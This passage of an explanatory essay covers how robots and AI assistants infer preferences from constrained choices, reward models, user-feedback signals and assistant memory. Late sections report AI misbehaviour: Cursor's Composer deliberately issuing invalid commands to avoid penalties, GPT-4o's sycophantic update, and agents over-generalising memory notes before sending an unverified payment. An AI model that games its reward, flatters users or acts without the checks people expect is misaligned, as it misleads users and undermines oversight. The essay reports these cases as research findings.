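Here C is the set of options the robot thinks the person had, c is the option they picked, θ is a hypothesis about their values, and r_θ(c) is the reward c would give them under that hypothesis. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably people pick the best option, and when it is 0 they pick at random. This is the multinomial logit again, with exp(β × r_θ(c)) as the attraction of option c.

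After each choice, the robot multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by the probability of that choice, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1:

new belief in θ ∝ P(c | θ, C) × old belief in θ

The robot observes the person's choice, c, but has to assume the set of options they chose from, C. This is easy when the person compares two given options, such as two chatbot answers. It is harder when they show the robot how to carry a cup, because C contains every way they could have carried it.

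### A packet of peanuts

In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer packet that contains more. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The cheaper packet was in the choice set but not the consideration set. Freedman and colleagues call the robot's error *choice set misspecification* because they use "choice set" for the options a person was able to weigh.

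Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either the shopper likes flashy packaging and values the flashy packet at 1 more than the cheap one, or the shopper wants good value and values the cheap packet at 1 more. The shopper has to buy one of the packets, and β is 2. A shopper who notices both packets buys the preferred one with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88 per cent. A shopper who notices only the flashy packet always buys it.

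| What the robot assumes | Chance of buying flashy if the shopper likes flashy packaging | Chance of buying flashy if the shopper wants value | Belief that the shopper likes flashy packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper noticed both packets | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| The shopper noticed only the flashy packet | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| There was a half chance that the shopper noticed the cheap packet | 94% | 56% | 63% |

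The purchase gave no information about the shopper's taste, so the right belief is 50 per cent. Repeat purchases make the mistake worse. If the shopper buys the flashy packet five times without ever noticing the other, a robot that assumes both were noticed becomes more than 99.9 per cent sure of a taste the shopper may not have.

### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues tested different errors in four simulated 20-by-20 grids, each with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person wanted to reach the goal quickly and avoid lava, and showed the robot the best route from a limited set. The robot interpreted this route twice, once assuming the person's true set of routes and once assuming a wrong set. It then planned its own route from each interpretation.

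*Regret* is how much worse the robot did, by the person's true values, because it used the wrong set of options. It is negative when the wrong set happens to lead to a better route. Freedman and colleagues left out cases where the person did something the robot had thought impossible, because the robot could then tell that its set was wrong and fall back on safe behaviour.

They ran 24 trials of each kind of error. In the table, the best option is the one the person would like most across both sets.

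| The robot's set, compared with the person's | Did the person have the best option? | Usual effect on the robot's confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some options missing | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Extra options | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| Extra options | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

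The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the options didn't make the robot's behaviour better or worse. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

The 0.04 and −0.04 are exact opposites because, if the person would pick the same route from either set, swapping the robot's set with the person's turns missing options into extra ones and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average if each pair of sets is equally likely either way round. Real robots are unlikely to meet this condition because, according to *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020), existing methods often assume that a person could have demonstrated anything the robot can physically do. That assumption errs only by including extra options.

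### Learning the opposite of the truth

The worst cases arise when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose someone can take a route through five squares of lava or a route through eight, and takes the route through five. The robot considers two equally likely hypotheses, that every square of lava is worth −1 to this person or that every square is worth +1. As before, β is 2.

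| Routes the robot assumes, by squares of lava | Belief that the person dislikes lava |
|---|---|
| 5 and 8 (the truth) | More than 99% |
| 4, 5 and 8 | 98% |
| 4 and 5 | 12% |

Wrongly assuming that the person had a better route does little harm here, because the robot still sees that they avoided the eight-square route. If the robot also leaves out the eight-square route, the person seems to have gone out of their way to cross lava. In one of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the person's route was the longest in the robot's set and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both long routes and lava.

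If the robot's set contains all of the person's options and the person had at least two, the set must include something worse than what they chose. This guarantee doesn't apply to the peanuts example because the shopper noticed only one packet. To a shopper who wants value, the flashy packet is the worst option in the robot's set, even though the robot hasn't left anything out.

Freedman and colleagues drew most of their option sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In a fifth grid, they gave the simulated person a more human bias by having the person consider only routes that end at the goal. The person therefore overlooked a route that avoided lava and showed the robot a long route that crossed some lava. The robot assumed the person had rejected the lava-free route, and its regret was 0.67.

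Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options. A large set is more likely to include the bad options the person turned down, which makes the worst reversals less likely. They also note that the set with extra options did slightly better than the true one when the person had the best option. But that average, −0.04, is small compared with the variation between trials, so this is weak evidence that extra options help.

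### Assuming too few options on purpose

Jonnavittula and Losey, at Virginia Tech, recommend the opposite. They study robot arms for people with disabilities, who often can't make the arm do what they want. In their main example, someone uses a joystick to teach an arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the user wanting to keep the coffee in the cup and wanting to spill it, each quarter of a cup spilled changes the reward by 1, and β is 2. If the robot assumes that the user could have spilled none, one quarter, half, three quarters or all of the coffee, it then assigns a 98 per cent probability to the user wanting to spill it. If it assumes that the only alternative was to spill everything, it assigns an 88 per cent probability to the user wanting to keep the coffee in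 the cup. If it assumes that the user had no alternative, both probabilities stay at 50 per cent.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that the worst cases differ in the same way. They assume a perfectly rational person, so a single choice rules out any values under which another option in the robot's set would have been better. If the robot's set includes a better option that the person didn't have, the choice can rule out the person's true values and leave the robot certain of the wrong ones. If the set includes only options the person had, the choice is still the best of them, so it never rules out the person's true values. At worst, the set contains only the choice itself, and the robot learns nothing.

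To use this result, a robot needs a small set of things the person could really have done. It can't wait for the person to demonstrate them all, because people teaching a task avoid showing bad ways to do it. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29 per cent chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations. Their robot therefore generates alternatives by altering what the user did. Some are noisier versions, some use fewer joystick commands, and some hold the joystick steadier. Most spill more coffee than the user did, so the robot infers that the user was trying not to spill.

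In a test of this, ten students used a simple joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. They tried to throw away rubbish behind an obstacle, stack a marker while the arm moved erratically, and carry coffee while the arm tilted. The robot learned to copy their mistakes when it assumed they could have demonstrated anything. When it assumed a small set of options, it came closer to what the students wanted, and they rated it higher. It also did better than a robot that considered only noisier versions of their demonstrations.

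Assuming a small set of options is cautious, but it rules out fewer explanations, so the robot needs more demonstrations to learn from a skilled user. The robot also treats what the user did as roughly the best they could do. If a skilled user deliberately tips out a little coffee because the cup is too full, a robot that compares this only with clumsier attempts will conclude that they wanted to keep all of it. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because each task was designed to stop the students from demonstrating what they wanted.

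### Which options to add and which to leave out

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The worst reversals come from including good options that the person didn't have and leaving out bad ones that the person rejected. Freedman and colleagues' large set restores the bad options. Jonnavittula and Losey remove the good options that the person didn't have, and add bad ones by including clumsier versions of the demonstration. In the grid experiments, a set that only left out some of the person's options had an average regret of 0.04, while a set with extra options had 0.23 when the best of them was out of the person's reach. Those results don't count against a small set, as long as it contains something worse than what the person did.

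The two studies disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that extra options make a robot too confident, but in the grids extra options usually made it less confident than it should have been. The proof applies only to perfectly rational people. If people sometimes make mistakes, an extra option can make the robot less confident. Suppose the robot also assumes that the peanut shopper passed over a third, even flashier packet. Someone who likes flashy packaging would value that packet at 1 more than the one they bought, while someone who wants value would rank the two equally. Passing over the flashiest packet is therefore evidence against a taste for flashy packaging, and the robot's belief that the shopper has that taste falls from 88 to 52 per cent.

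Imperfect rationality isn't the whole explanation, though. Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated people with various levels of rationality driving, balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft with limited vision or control. Extra options still made the robot too confident. The effect on confidence seems to depend on which options the robot adds, so a designer can't assume that a larger set is either the cautious or the reckless choice.

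### People neglect the number of options too

People also misjudge what a choice shows. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* (Hu, Moon and VanEpps, 2026) reports six experiments with 10,092 American adults, which tested whether observers allow for the number of options someone had. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Hu works, participants in the first experiment read about ordering from a restaurant menu with either two or six side dishes. Some chose a dish themselves and rated how much they liked it, while others saw someone else's choice and predicted how much that person would like it.

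People who chose for themselves liked their dish more when they had six options, because a longer menu is more likely to include something that suits them. Observers underestimated this effect. They seem able to reason about it, because they did better when they considered menus of different sizes together, when the choice was described as a ranking, or when they had to recall the menu's size first. In *Choice Context Matters*, Misbach (2026) quotes VanEpps, who says people "just don't naturally attend to it".

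The observers had the right information but gave it too little weight, whereas a robot that uses the formula will account for the number of options but may have the wrong list. The observers' neglect could still affect robots if the engineers who decide which options to assume, or who check whether an inferred preference looks plausible, don't ask what else the person could have done.

### Learning the options along with the values

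If the robot knows what was possible each time, it can correct for the limits on a person's choices. An early paper on the problem, *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2010), gives the example of a poor graduate student who would rather drive but usually walks. Its program records the feasible alternatives with each choice. If someone picks the plane three times as often as the train when both are possible, and the train five times as often as the bicycle, the program uses the logit's ratio assumption to infer that they would pick the plane fifteen times as often as the bicycle.

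Li, Cushing and colleagues tested the program on simulated users whose least favourite plans were most often possible. A learner that only counted what users did was slightly worse than chance at identifying which of two plans they preferred, while the corrected one recovered nearly all of their preferences. The method assumes that what is possible doesn't depend on what people want. As an exception, they mention the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

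Robots usually don't know which options a person had. Much current work still takes those options as given, including *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training language models, names the need for complete information about the options as a limitation of learning from demonstrations.

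A robot could instead treat the options as something else to infer. The robot that gave the shopper a half chance of noticing the cheap packet did a simple version of this. After one purchase of the flashy packet, it holds these beliefs:

| | Noticed the cheap packet | Didn't notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Likes flashy packaging | 29% | 33% |
| Wants value | 4% | 33% |

The two unknowns are now linked. The robot's belief that the shopper likes flashy packaging rises from 63 to 88 per cent if it learns that the shopper had noticed the cheap packet, and falls to 50 if it learns that the shopper hadn't. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates the preferences and decision-making flaws of language models together, describes the same kind of trade-off between explanations.

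More purchases may not show whether the shopper likes flashy packaging or just never noticed the cheap packet. Suppose the shopper either always notices the cheap packet or never does. After five purchases of the flashy packet, the robot's belief that the shopper likes flashy packaging is 60 per cent, lower than after one. Even a shopper with that taste would quite likely have bought the cheap packet by now if they had noticed it, so the five purchases mainly suggest that they never did. If the shopper has a separate 50 per cent chance of noticing the cheap packet on each visit, five purchases raise the belief to 93 per cent. The robot's conclusion depends on which kind of inattention it assumes, and the drug-plan records suggest that real attention is a mixture of both. Without some such assumption, the robot could only narrow the range of possible tastes, as the study of insurance deductibles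 did.

The recent work closest to learning both together models how people interpret one another. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) consider two people who share a burrito, taking bites from the same end. They may be sharing because they are close, or because the food truck was about to run out. A language model first proposes what else the pair could have done, such as fetching a knife or leaving. It then scores each action for how well it would satisfy them, how much effort it would take and how much personal contact it would involve. A second model uses these scores to infer how much they wanted the food, what the physical situation was and how close they are. It subtracts effort and discomfort from an action's value, much as the formula for the shy wine buyer subtracted a social cost. The closer the pair are, the smaller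 the discomfort.

In six experiments with 1,554 people, the model's inferences resembled those that people made from the same stories. This tests whether the model reasons as people do, but people can also neglect the options someone had, so it doesn't test whether the model identifies what that person really wanted. The language model also sets the list of alternatives before the inference begins, so a wrong list would cause the same errors as in the grids.

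Other researchers assume the robot already knows what the person values (the reward) and have it infer which constraints the person was obeying, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that even when the reward is known, different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so methods look for the smallest set that explains them well. If the values were unknown too, favouring fewer constraints could make the robot repeat the peanut mistake, because a taste for flashy packaging explains the purchase without any constraint.

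In some tasks, the robot doesn't need to know which options the person had. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, reward a robot for getting closer to the end point of a demonstration and ignore the movements the person used to get there. People demonstrated how to pick up an object using a joystick that moved a robot arm along only one axis at a time. A robot that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds, while theirs moved along several axes at once and took 12. But the method needs a clear goal, and it assumes that the person reached the right one. That was true with the joystick, which limited only how people reached the object, but the peanut shopper may have preferred a different packet from the one they ended up with.

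A robot can also look for signs that its model of the person is incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much unrecorded information it would take to make puzzling choices look sensible. If the amount is large, the robot should put less trust in the values it inferred. This check wouldn't catch the peanut mistake, because a shopper who always buys the flashy packet looks consistent.

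The robot can then ask for better evidence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot estimates how much attention a person gave each feature of a task in their demonstrations. It explains which features are still unclear, and the person gives more demonstrations to clarify them. In the shop, the equivalent would be to point out the cheap packet and see which one the shopper buys next.

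## Ratings and votes on chatbot answers

Developers of AI assistants often learn what people want by showing them two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. The robots had to guess what else a person could have done, but here the developer knows both options. The votes train a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a numerical score, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

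Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The formula is the multinomial logit with two options and no outside option. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, it predicts that 73 per cent of voters will choose A. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If three out of four voters choose A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. The reward model calculates scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has voted on. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers with high scores.

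### Votes between two poor answers

Only the difference between the scores matters in this formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A vote therefore doesn't show whether the winning answer was good. Some services let people vote that both answers are bad, which restores the option of choosing neither.

| | Forced vote: A | Forced vote: B | With a third button: A | With a third button: B | Both bad |
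|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe question | 60 | 40 | 57 | 38 | 5 |
| Tax question | 60 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60 |

The forced votes make the two questions look identical, with A ahead by 0.41 in both. Adding the third button leaves A's lead unchanged but shows that most people reject both tax answers. If "both bad" has a fixed score of 0, the better recipe answer scores 2.43 and the better tax answer scores −0.92. The example assumes that people who reject both answers would have split three to two in a forced vote, like everyone else. If they would have chosen at random, the forced vote would also understate A's lead.

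The meaning of the "both are bad" button can change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes ran from May 2023 to August 2024 and covered models that stayed the same throughout. In fourteen pairs of models that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. Yet among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

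The rise also appeared among returning voters, whom the site identified by network address. Chen, Zheng and Zhu conclude that people's standards rose as AI improved. They didn't have the text of the prompts, so harder questions could explain part of the rise. However, it persisted when they allowed for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. A "both bad" vote from 2023 therefore doesn't mean quite the same as one from 2024. They largely corrected for this by estimating each month's change from votes on other unchanged models, which cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

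### Answers the assistant never writes

Even a "both bad" vote doesn't show what the person wanted instead. Suppose someone asks for a cover letter and would prefer the assistant to ask about the job first. If the assistant always starts with a draft, the person can only choose between drafts, and no number of votes will show that they wanted a question. The reward model would still score a clarifying question, but it would be extrapolating from votes on drafts.

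Such extrapolation can go wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chat product built on the language model Llama 3.1. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. But when real users tried the twelfth version, a measure of how much they used the product fell by 2.9 per cent. The developers think training had pushed the answers into a range where the reward model was unreliable, and they now try to keep this rate below 65 per cent for new versions. Lower use doesn't prove that people liked the answers less, but it shows that higher scores from the reward model didn't mean more use.

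Some developers use simulated users to fill gaps in the feedback from real ones. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict how a user would reply to each of several drafts. The user sees only one draft, so a simulated user supplies the replies to the others. Those replies depend on the simulator's assumptions, so a developer who wants evidence from real users has to show some of them the kind of answer they haven't been seeing.

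### What voters notice

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website that has collected more than 250,000 votes since October 2024. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose one. The team lists several influences on votes that may have little to do with how good an answer is. People may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that use more emojis. They may think less of a model that responds slowly, and some may vote without reading both answers carefully.

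Termignon and colleagues haven't measured these effects. Careless voting does the most damage when careless voters favour a particular style. Suppose 80 per cent of careful readers prefer the shorter of two answers, but half of all voters are careless. If the careless voters choose at random, the shorter answer gets 65 per cent of the vote, so the reward model ranks it first but understates its lead. If they all pick the longer answer, the shorter one gets only 40 per cent, and the reward model wrongly ranks the longer one first.

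The website could measure the effect of delay by holding back randomly chosen answers for a few seconds. The effect of length is harder to isolate, because a longer answer may also contain more of what the person wanted. The site doesn't ask visitors for their age, job or education, so nobody can reweight the votes to represent the French public. Termignon and colleagues think people often avoid work-related or confidential questions because the site may publish their prompts. The votes may therefore be a poor guide to what people want at work.

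The order of the answers is easier to correct for. A service can show each pair in both orders and add a bonus for first place to the Bradley-Terry formula. If A wins 70 per cent of votes when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second, A's score is 0.42 higher than B's, and coming first adds another 0.42.

Recent work has applied such corrections to AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. *DIAL* (2026) removes the effect of order from AI judges' preferences, then uses a limited number of human votes to decide how much to rely on them. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five answers at a time, shuffled before each judgement. They ranked the answer in a given position first between 17.9 and 22.4 per cent of the time, depending on the position. If order had no effect, the figure would be 20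 per cent for every position. Neither result shows how much order affects human voters, or whether correcting their votes would produce a better assistant.

### Signals from ordinary use

People using an assistant usually see one answer at a time and never vote. They leave other signals, but each of these can come from a constraint rather than from the preference it seems to show.

| Signal | What it seems to show | What could produce it instead |
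|---|---|---|
| Vote for one of two answers | The answer is good | Both answers were poor, or the person read only one |
| Thumbs up or down | Users in general like or dislike the answer | Only people with strong feelings clicked, and they had no other answer to compare |
| Regenerating | The person disliked the answer | Asking again was the only way to see another option |
| Editing | The person disliked the draft | The assistant didn't know a name or date, or an employer requires certain wording |
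| Copying | The person liked the answer | The person had a deadline and no better draft |
| Accepting a suggestion | The person preferred it to the alternatives | Only one suggestion appeared, and accepting it was easier than typing |
| Silence | The person was satisfied, or wasn't | The person didn't notice the feedback buttons or had no reason to use them |

The main difficulty with thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes is that satisfied and dissatisfied users may vote at different rates. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 2 per cent of them click thumbs-up and 20 per cent of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the service records 16 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. Only 29 per cent of the votes are favourable, although 80 per cent of users are satisfied. Propensity weighting would correct this if the service knew how often each group votes, but, as with the song ratings, it can't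 learn those rates from the votes alone.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested a correction that groups conversations by topic and estimates how often people respond in each group. They took answers scored by GPT-4, treated the scores as the truth and simulated which users would click. The uncorrected share of favourable clicks was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points when they supplied rough information about response rates, but versions without this information were off by 22 to 33 points.

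A company probably can't get this information from its own feedback records, despite Morandi and Viswanathan's claim that it can, because the records don't show how many of the silent users were satisfied. A survey of randomly chosen users would be a safer source, as long as most of them replied. The correction also hasn't been tested on real users' clicks.

Similarly, users may like an answer without copying it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that people copy an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy it. People often copy factual answers but rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, however much they like it. Suppose 60 per cent of users like a factual answer and 60 per cent like a casual one. Half of those who like the factual answer copy it, but only 5 per cent of those who like the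 casual one do. Of the users who don't copy the factual answer, 43 per cent like it, compared with 59 per cent for the casual answer. A learner that treats not copying as dislike would underrate both answers, and the casual one far more.

Their method estimates how likely people are to like each answer and how likely they are to act on it. They tested it on three sets of rated answers, hiding some of the favourable ratings to imitate people who like an answer but don't copy it. In one set, the method explained 79 per cent of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 55 per cent for a learner that treated uncopied answers as disliked. But the method has to make assumptions about how copying varies between answers, and simulated copies can't show whether those assumptions hold for real users.

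A complaint in a user's next message gives more detail than a click. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for only a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. The method calculates how probable each word of the answer would have been if the model's input had included the objection. Training then favours the words that become more probable. The method gets no training signal from people who give up and leave.

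### Suggestions that programmers accept

Programming tools can train directly on what users accept. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

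0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. The actual reward is more complicated. For example, it also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. The higher rate could therefore come entirely from holding back suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That would spare them distractions, but the higher rate doesn't show that the suggestions improved. The record also can't show what programmers would have done with suggestions they never saw.

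Whether programmers accept code suggestions depends heavily on timing. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, used typing speed and other activity to decide when to offer suggestions. Acceptance rose from 18.4 to 34.2 per cent, although their filter did not use the code itself. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal. A suggestion dismissed this way was not in the programmer's consideration set, even though it was on the screen.

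Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, on whether its edits stay in the code and whether users send dissatisfied messages. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in a live test Composer's edits stayed 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied messages fell by 3.13 per cent. It also describes two ways the training went wrong. The team at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. In both cases, missing evidence counted as neutral, so the model could avoid a penalty by not producing evidence. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures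 and the second by changing the reward.

An edit can also stay in the code because nobody checked it, and neither Cursor team reports correcting for this. The 0.3-second rule catches hasty rejections but not hasty acceptances. None of these studies tests a way to distinguish people who regenerate an answer because they disliked it from those who only want a second option.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI noted that user feedback sometimes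 favours agreeable answers, and believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI later said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and in a subsequent statement it called the decision to release the update "the wrong call".

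OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, so their effect can't be measured from this case. But correcting for which users leave ratings would probably not have solved the problem. Even if every user had rated, each would have judged a single answer soon after reading it, without seeing a franker one and before acting on the advice. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may really like it at that moment and still regret following it.

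### Asking people what they want

A developer could avoid these signals by asking people what they value, but people's replies don't always match what they rate highly. The PRISM dataset, collected in late 2023, lets researchers compare the two. Participants first rated how important it was to them that an AI's answers be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then had up to seven conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who also studied the "both are bad" button, analysed 29,347 of these answers in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. The answers came from 21 models and were rated by 1,396 participants.

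They compared answers to the same prompt, allowing for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. Of the features they measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in refusals and disclaimers went with a rating 2.14 points lower. The survey hadn't asked about either. People may have preferred longer answers because they were more informative, rather than for their length itself. The models also had a length limit, and half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, so the ratings give little evidence of whether people would like much longer ones.

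Chen, Zheng and Zhu then tested whether people gave more credit for the qualities they had called important. At first they measured them from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. When a person's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the credit they gave for an extra standard deviation of the matching text feature rose by 0.09 points on average, which is indistinguishable from zero.

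The match was better when they used other participants' ratings of how strong each model was on each quality. The same difference in priority then raised the credit by 0.93 points, so the weak result was partly due to crude text measures. But 0.93 points is still small compared with the 52-point span of a typical participant's ratings in one conversation.

Specific requests were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. Yet this hardly helped predict which answers a particular person would prefer. A model that used no personal information ranked 65.8 per cent of pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and adding their written feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better general model, also without personal information, raised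 it by 1.11 points. People differed consistently in how much they valued length, but about six conversations each were too few to estimate one person's taste reliably.

People can also be wrong about when they want help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary work emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them answer. The 16 emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Across 750 choices, the wish for help had a correlation of 0.60 with effort and about zero with urgency. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first on average.

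Urgency and effort ranked closely, with averages of 2.06 and 2.18. A rule that weighted the factors by these stated rankings predicted 57.7 per cent of the choices, slightly worse than the 58.9 per cent for a rule with equal weights. A rule based on what people had chosen reached 61.3 per cent, but Lai and colleagues took its weights from the same set of choices, which gave it an advantage.

One explanation they offer is social desirability, since needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. Another is that urgent emails are more stressful and so easier to remember. They tested neither. Researchers could test the first by assuring randomly chosen participants that nobody could link their rankings to them, and checking whether those participants ranked effort higher. If they did, the survey would have the same flaw as the shop counter, where customers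 avoided asking for what they wanted.

More specific questions may work better. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest asking people directly about visible features such as length and checking their replies against later choices, but they haven't tried this. The replies may also apply only to some conversations. In PRISM, people valued length more when their prompt was longer or the topic was controversial, so someone who wants a short answer to one question may want a long one to the next.

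## Preferences stored in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now write notes about their users and consult those notes in later conversations, so one misread choice can affect many answers. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight. No window seats are left, so the traveller takes an aisle seat, and the assistant saves the note "prefers aisle seats". On the next three flights both kinds of seat are available, but the assistant lists aisle seats first, and the traveller books one each time. Developers do use memory to order options. *MemRerank* (2026), for example, describes a preference memory designed for re-ordering products.

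Each booking seems to confirm the note, much as a recommender's suggestions seem to confirm its guesses. Suppose the assistant starts with equal odds that the traveller prefers window or aisle seats, and assumes that people book their favourite 80 per cent of the time when they choose freely. An aisle booking is four times as likely from someone who prefers the aisle as from someone who prefers the window. If the assistant treats all four bookings as free choices, the odds reach 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1, a 99.6 per cent probability that the traveller prefers the aisle. But the first booking gave no information about window seats, and the other three partly reflect the order in which the assistant listed the seats.

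### From one occasion to a standing rule

No published experiment seems to test notes that an assistant wrote after a constrained choice. The closest is *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), which studied notes made from instructions. While an AI agent carried out a minor chore, such as deleting an old file, the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent then wrote a note for later sessions. An AI judge rated 93 per cent of 599 such notes as broader than the instruction. In one, the agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

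With this note in memory, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten trials. Without it, the agent always checked first. Across 100 simulated everyday tasks, notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from under 1 to 79 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 1 to 5 per cent for the stronger Claude Fable 5. Inferring "prefers aisle seats" from "booked an aisle seat when the windows were gone" is a similar leap, but these results don't show how often assistants make it.

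Even an accurate note can cause trouble if the assistant applies it to the wrong request. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, tested this with 690 requests and 3,557 remembered preferences, of which 2,569 didn't apply to the request. They first asked four language models only whether each preference applied, then asked the same models to write the answers. An AI judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the preferences that didn't apply showed in those answers.

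The models often used preferences that they could identify as irrelevant. In one set of requests, Google's Gemma 4 correctly rejected 99 per cent of the preferences that didn't apply, yet its answers scored 9.44 for using them. When a smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, had to decide and then answer in one reply, the share it correctly rejected fell from 84 to 19 per cent. Jang and colleagues found that having to write an answer next made the models more likely to apply preferences in general, but hardly affected their ability to tell which ones were relevant.

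Making the decision in a separate step reduced Gemma's score from 9.44 to 1.06. The improvement was much smaller, between 0.9 and 1.8 points across the four models, when the models had to work out the preferences from earlier conversations. That is closer to the traveller's case, where nobody stated a preference for aisle seats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead trains a reward model on people's judgements of whether and how a memory should influence an answer.

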